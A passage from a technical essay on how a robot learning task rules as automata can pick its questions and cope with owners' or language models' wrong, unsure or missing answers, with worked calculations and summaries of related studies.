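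Research on reward functions gives some idea of which requests to make first. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of simulated feedback about rewards that are weighted sums of features. Demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards after five pieces of feedback, but comparisons left the smallest range when feedback was unlimited.

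The result for small budgets does not apply directly to task automata. Larian and colleagues assume that a demonstration is at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point, so one demonstration gives the learner many comparisons. A demonstration of wdr gives the robot only one accepted trace, unless the robot also assumes, as DISS does, that the owner would probably have used other routes if they were acceptable.

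Their other main result is more useful here. They prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible, and that a second environment can remove some of this ambiguity. In their experiments, a teacher that chose its environments and feedback carefully produced rewards that worked perfectly or almost perfectly in environments the learner had never seen. Random feedback with the same budget worked less well. In a task with lava, many random comparisons were useless because the two paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava.

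The same should hold for the robot. A demonstration will reveal the most if the robot starts wet, close to the charger and far from the dryer, because the two automata then lead to very different routes. If the dryer is beside the charger, the robot would do better to ask for a label.

### Explaining the question

People may give better answers if they know what the robot is unsure about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Asking Smarter Questions* with 12 participants, who compared simulated paths of a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The arm had to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and keep away from a laptop and a person. Earlier demonstrations had left either the distance to the laptop or the distance to the person unclear.

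Each participant tried four versions of the system. In two of them, the robot named the unclear feature and asked the participant to focus on it. One of these two versions, and one of the other two, started from a belief that kept what the demonstrations had taught about the other features and discarded the misleading part. Participants answered ten comparisons for each unclear feature in each version.

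Both changes significantly improved the reward the robot learned, and they helped more together than separately. Participants also found the questions with explanations easier to answer, understood their purpose better and reported a lower workload. However, participants did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they did not clearly prefer the questions with explanations. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature relative to the others.

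The study also allows a rough comparison with demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the same three researchers had explained what was unclear and asked people to guide the arm by hand. Those participants rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the people who answered comparisons. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrations and 17.4 for comparisons, but this difference was not statistically significant, and most of it came from the physical effort. The two groups were made up of different people, with only 12 in each. Demonstrating with a remote control might not be much harder for an owner than answering questions.

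This is good evidence that explanations help, but it concerns weights on features rather than orders of events. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of unclear features. In the water-and-charger task, this would mean telling the robot in advance that wetness might matter, which is information it doesn't have. A robot that has found wr by comparing two candidates could at least explain where they differ: "I have recharged without getting wet, and I have recharged after drying off. I don't know whether the drying was necessary." QSM does something similar when it separates the familiar part of a run from the part in question.

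An explanation of this kind seems safer with a label than with a comparison. If the robot asks its owner to focus on wetness and compare wr with wdr, even a lenient owner will probably choose wdr, since a dry robot is better when nothing else counts. The 2023 method would learn nothing from that choice, and REMAP with two outputs would wrongly treat wr as forbidden. In the simulations of Merker and colleagues, explained comparisons also helped at first but sometimes did harm later, because the answers contained no information about how to balance the named feature against the others. The owner of a wet robot with a flat battery has to balance features in this way, and can do so when answering yes or no to wr.

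## What if the answer is wrong, uncertain or unavailable?

The earlier calculation assumed that the owner always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e. If wr is allowed, the robot gains g only when the owner correctly says yes. If wr is forbidden, the robot loses L whenever the owner mistakenly says yes. Asking and obeying the answer is therefore worth

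(1 − p)(1 − e)g − peL − c.

With p = 0.5, g = 10, L = 100 and c = 1, this comes to 4 − 55e. It is 4 if the owner is never wrong, 1.25 at an error rate of 5%, and −1.5 at 10%. Refusing is worth 0, so it is better than asking once the error rate passes about 7.3%.

The error rate that the robot can tolerate depends heavily on p:

| p | Best option without asking | Value of asking | Asking is best up to an error rate of |
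|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | act (4.5) | 8.5 − 14.5e | 28% |
| 0.09 | act (0.1) | 8.1 − 18.1e | 44% |
| 0.5 | refuse (0) | 4 − 55e | 7.3% |
| 0.8 | refuse (0) | 1 − 82e | 1.2% |

If the robot would otherwise act, asking even an unreliable owner helps, because some of the owner's "no" answers prevent harm. But if wr is probably forbidden, the robot would have refused without asking, and asking creates the risk that it acts on a mistaken "yes".

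A mistaken yes does more damage than a mistaken no. At p = 0.5, each percentage point of mistaken yeses lowers the value of asking by 0.5, and each percentage point of mistaken noes by 0.05. The robot should therefore word its question so that a careless answer is likely to be no, and avoid questions like "Shall I carry on?", which is easy to answer yes to without thinking.

### Asking again

Because mistaken yeses cause most of the loss, the robot can ask a second time only when the first answer is yes, and act only if both answers are yes. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the other. At p = 0.5, the first answer is yes half the time, so the robot asks 1.5 questions on average. The robot gets two yeses 81% of the time when the right answer is yes, and 1% of the time when it is no. The policy's expected value is 0.5 × 0.81 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 − 1.5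 = 2.05, compared with −1.5 for asking a single question.

However, one person's mistakes often aren't independent. An owner who wrongly thinks the robot is waterproof will say yes both times. If all the errors are of this kind, asking again is worth −2, which is worse than asking once. If half are, asking again is worth about 0.1.

Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, call an error persistent if the most likely answer to a question is the wrong one. Repeating the question then makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini 30 times whether each of a set of binary numbers was divisible by three. For several numbers, most of the answers were wrong.

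The CAPAL algorithm decides whether two histories belong to the same state by comparing the answers for many continuations of both, so it does not rely on any single answer. If each answer is wrong with probability η, two histories that belong to the same state will still seem to differ on a share 2η(1 − η) of the continuations, which is 18% when η is 10%. CAPAL assigns two histories to different states only if they differ clearly more often than that.

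This test would probably miss the drying rule. Under that rule, "nothing has happened" and "the robot has entered water" differ on only one continuation, an immediate recharge, because any later visit to water or a dryer makes the earlier history irrelevant. That is one of seven continuations that end in a recharge after at most two other events. With 10% errors, the two histories would seem to differ on about 27% of the seven, which is below the 30% limit in the paper's worked example. The robot would have to find the difference another way, such as from a counterexample.

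Asking a second person helps if their mistakes have a different cause from the first person's. Two members of a household who have read the same faulty manual will tend to be wrong about the same things.

### What one false label does

A learner keeps each answer as a constraint on every later automaton, so one wrong answer can do harm long after it was given.

Suppose a strict owner says yes to wr by mistake. The intended rule no longer fits, and every three-state machine that does fit accepts every recharge, including wwr and dwr. If the owner later correctly says no to dwr, the smallest consistent machine has four states. One such machine forbids a wet recharge only if the robot used the dryer earlier in the episode, a rule that no owner is likely to want.

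A mistaken no can also leave the robot with the wrong machine. Suppose the owner correctly rejects wr, then misreads the question about dr and rejects that too. Two of the five rules that three states allow remain. Both require a dry robot that has rolled over a drying tile to visit the dryer again before it recharges. One of them also accepts wwr. If the robot asks about wwr and the owner says no, the only rule left is wrong, and the robot has met no contradiction that could have revealed the mistake.

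### Finding contradictory answers

If the learner doesn't limit the number of states, some automaton fits any set of labels in which no trace has two different verdicts. Answers about different traces can therefore contradict each other only when the learner sets a limit. A solver can then report that no automaton fits, and the robot has to identify which answers are responsible.

To find which labels conflict, the robot gives each label an extra true-or-false variable that switches it on or off. If the solver finds no solution with every label on, it can return a set of labels that cannot all hold, called an *unsatisfiable core*. The robot can shrink the core by switching off one label at a time and leaving it off if the others still conflict.

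Suppose the owner mistakenly answers yes to wr and correctly answers no to dwr. With a limit of three states and the assumption that nothing counts as success before a recharge, the core contains four labels: r, wr and wdr succeed, and dwr fails. If we remove any one of them, some three-state machine fits the other three. The robot itself saw r and wdr succeed, so it should suspect the owner's two answers.

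The core doesn't show which of the two answers is wrong. If the yes to wr is wrong, the drying rule fits everything else, and if the no to dwr is wrong, the lenient rule does. Both answers may also be right, and the limit of three states may be too low. The robot could ask about wwr, which the drying rule rejects and the lenient rule accepts. It could also show the owner the conflict: "You said I may recharge straight after the water, but not if I used the dryer before I went in. Is that what you meant?" Showing the conflict seems better than repeating either question, because it might expose a misunderstanding that repetition would not.

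Alternatively, the learner can treat labels as evidence that other evidence may outweigh. Parac and colleagues use a learner that gives each example a penalty and minimises the size of the machine plus the penalties for the examples the machine fails to fit. The machine must fit any example with an infinite penalty.

Finite penalties are risky for wr. In the encoding used earlier, the three-state machine takes 14 more bits to describe than the two-state machine. If the owner is right 95% of the time, the penalty for contradicting a no is log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits. The learner would therefore treat the first three noes as errors and adopt the drying rule only after the fourth, even if all four answers were independent. It would be safer to give a no about a risky ordering an infinite penalty until the owner withdraws that answer.

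### "Unsure" and silence

An owner who doesn't know the answer should be able to say so. Suppose the owner knows the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise guesses. Half the guesses are wrong, so the error rate is 10% and asking is worth −1.5 at p = 0.5. If the owner can instead say "unsure" and the robot then refuses, asking is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 3.

An "unsure" answer should affect what the robot does now, but the robot should not store it as a label. At p = 0.5, the robot should refuse to recharge while wet, but keep both candidate machines and record wr as unresolved. If it stores the answer as a "no", it can no longer distinguish an owner who objects from one who has never thought about the matter.

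If the owner doesn't reply, the robot is in the same position as if the owner had said "unsure". If the owner replies with probability a and is always correct, asking at p = 0.5 is worth 5a − 1, so the robot should ask if the chance of a reply is above 20%. The threshold is also 20% at p = 0.05, but in that case the robot acts if no reply comes.

### The L\*LM experiments

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested "unsure" answers in 2024, with the language model Mixtral-8x7B in place of a person. Their query loop ignores such an answer and draws another trace. The model received a written description of the water-and-charger task, and the learner received two demonstrations. The researchers varied four things:

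- whether the description included the drying rule or had "unknown" in its place
- whether the model could answer "unsure"
- whether the learner used L\* or asked only about traces on which two small candidates differed
- how many queries it could ask in each round, from 0 to 32

Each automaton's score was its size plus how surprising the demonstrations were under it. With no queries, the learner never matched the true automaton's score within the allowed rounds. More queries tended to give better scores, and many runs found the true automaton exactly. Even with every rule in the description, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations.

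Allowing "unsure" clearly improved the results. Without that option, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was unsure and then gave a definite answer. The improvement was largest for L\*, which is surprising because L\* accepts only yes or no, and the researchers recorded "unsure" as "no". Perhaps "no" was right more often than the model's guesses, since most arbitrary sequences of tiles break some rule.

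Asking only about distinguishing traces did at least as well as L\* throughout, and much better when the description was incomplete or the model had no "unsure" option. L\* must fill every cell of its table, which requires questions about many traces that hardly matter. Any of these questions can produce a false label, which can force the learner to add a state. A question about a distinguishing trace carries the same risk, but a correct answer always eliminates a candidate.

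In the paper's sample answers, the model names one rule, checks it, and gives an answer, which can lead to such mistakes. For example, if it checked wr and began with the rule that the robot must recharge, it would output yes.

### When a language model can stand in for a person

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues added a test on the seven Tomita languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo each answered 30 membership queries per language. Error rates ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%. The researchers report that allowing the models to answer "unsure" reduced errors by up to 10%, but in the paper's detailed counts, the models gave as many wrong answers with the option as without it, plus one to three "unsure" answers per language.

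Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez tested GPT-4o on 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, each described briefly in words. The last two columns of the table give the share of automata that each algorithm learned exactly.

| How GPT-4o answered | Wrong answers | L\* | CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| After reasoning step by step | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| After reasoning and a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
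| After reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| By writing a program that answers | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

When only 1.3% of answers were wrong, L\* failed on about a third of the automata. CAPAL did better, but in these tests both had an equivalence oracle that always returned a correct counterexample when the learned automaton was wrong. When Chen and colleagues made that oracle miss up to 10% of the errors, CAPAL's success rate was still usually between 80% and 95%.

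By the earlier calculation, a question about wr is worthwhile at p = 0.5 if the error rate is 4.4%, but not if it is 15.6%. These rates are averages over tasks whose descriptions settled every answer, whereas the relevant error rate here is for orderings that the robot's instructions don't mention. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes in applying a written rule, but it could not read the drying rule from instructions that leave it out.

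Answers written as programs have the same limit. They gave the lowest error rate for GPT-4o with complete descriptions, but in the L\*LM study they never led to an adequate automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that the model answered the current question superficially and focused on writing a program that described everything it understood.

The more recent *CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) combines a model with corrections from people. It used GPT-5.5 to answer membership queries for an agent in Minecraft. For skills such as making a pickaxe, corrections come from the game, because the agent can see whether it has a pickaxe. For rules such as "sleep at night", the agent can't tell from the game what the user meant, so people supplied eight counterexamples for that rule, five for "mine only at night" and four for staying in one type of forest.

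In five trials of collecting diamonds and sleeping at night, CEDAR found a diamond and obeyed the rule about sleeping at night every time. None of the four versions of two rival program-writing systems did both in a single trial. However, the study did not test wrong or conflicting human counterexamples, and the researchers warn that a wrong one can steer the learner to the wrong automaton.

Corrections from the environment also miss some errors. When the researchers deliberately damaged correct skill automata, running them exposed the fault 94% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time for mining emerald ore.

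A language model can therefore replace a person when the answer follows from a text that the model has, or when a reliable test will catch its mistakes before they do harm. Neither condition holds for wr if the instructions omit the drying rule and the only test is to recharge while wet. The model could still give the robot grounds for suspicion, for example by pointing out that water and charging contacts are a bad combination. The robot can then raise p and ask its owner.

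### When "could not answer" becomes "no"

Some systems record a no when they fail to get an answer. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an agent answers its own membership queries, which are questions about whether a sequence of events earns a particular sequence of rewards. The agent tries to produce the events and gets an artificial reward for each one it reaches in the right order. If it has not succeeded after 500 episodes, it records a no, which it reverses if the sequence turns up later.

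If the agent has a 0.2% chance of producing a sequence in each episode and does not improve with practice, there is a 37% chance that it will never produce the sequence in 500 episodes. Xu and colleagues prove that the errors eventually disappear, but for their office grid of 108 squares and a machine with four states, the proof requires episodes of over 10³³ steps, while their office experiments used episodes of 200 to 800 steps.

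The method still worked well in simulation. On one office task, it reached an optimal policy after about 200,000 steps, while three rival methods had not reached one after a million. Wrongly answering "no" about a sequence of events that cannot happen does no harm as long as the agent stays in the same environment.

The demonstrator in Memarian and colleagues' work likewise answers no to impossible sequences, so dr can be recorded as a failure even though nobody objected to it. Together with a correct no to wr, this label leads to the same prohibition as the owner's misreading of dr.

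Such a prohibition can also persist, because a robot that follows its machine will avoid dr and never collect the evidence that dr is allowed. The agent of Xu and colleagues keeps exploring, so it may come across the missing sequence and correct the error.

Both systems use L\*, which requires a verdict in every cell of its table. With a solver, the robot can instead leave dr out of the formula. It can also record separately that it could not produce dr in this building, and ask the owner about it in words.

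Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point to work by Moeller and colleagues (2023) on learning from an incomplete teacher, one that cannot answer every membership query. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) gives an example where unanswered queries are useful. An online store crashes whenever a customer adds an item to the cart twice and then removes it. An automaton that gives the right verdict on every input needs 20 states, partly to keep track of logins and logouts. With an incomplete teacher, the algorithm finds a much shorter description of the bug.

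The algorithm looks for the smallest machine that fits the definite answers, so it fills the blanks with whatever verdicts keep the machine small. This is fine when either verdict would do. But if the robot left wr blank and took the smallest machine, it would get the two-state machine and recharge wet. An answer of "I don't know" doesn't mean that either verdict is acceptable, so the robot has to keep wr on its list of open disputes even though the solver ignores it.

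### When the robot misreads the events

A correct verdict can still produce a false label if the robot has recorded the wrong events. Suppose a wet robot dries off and recharges successfully, but its detector misses the dryer, so it records wr as a success. If the detector misses one dryer visit in a hundred, there is a 63% chance of at least one such record in 100 recharges that follow drying. False alarms have the same effect. If the water detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, the record of a ten-step trip over dry floor has about a 10% chance of including water.

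A learner that fits every label will drop the drying rule after just one such record, so in this case noise makes the learned machine more permissive. The robot also has good reason to trust the record, because the recharge did succeed.

Parac and colleagues show that a single detection may be weak evidence. In their example, a coffee detector is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee, but only two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. If the agent visits each square once, the detector gives on average 1.98 correct alarms and 1.06 false ones. An alarm should therefore raise the agent's belief that it has reached coffee to only 65%.

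Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps these probabilities instead of deciding at once what happened:

1. For each recorded episode, it samples several possible traces, including each event with the probability that it occurred.
2. It gives each sampled trace a penalty, so that the learner can ignore doubtful ones.
3. It adds traces generated from the current reward machine, because otherwise the learner might discard rare but valid traces as noise.
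4. It learns a new machine whenever the agent produces a trace that the current machine probably doesn't accept.

In simulated tasks, agents using Prob-IRM performed about as well as those with handmade reward machines and better than those that used a recurrent neural network for memory. The method handles errors in the events the agent detects, but it doesn't handle wrong verdicts, because it assumes that the agent knows for certain when an episode ends and whether it succeeded. Parac and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable if a person judges the result.

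Prob-IRM doesn't ask anyone what happened, but a robot with an owner nearby could. If its record shows an unexpected success for wr, it can ask "Did I go through the dryer just now?" before it changes the rule. An owner who was watching can answer even with no opinion on whether a wet robot may recharge.
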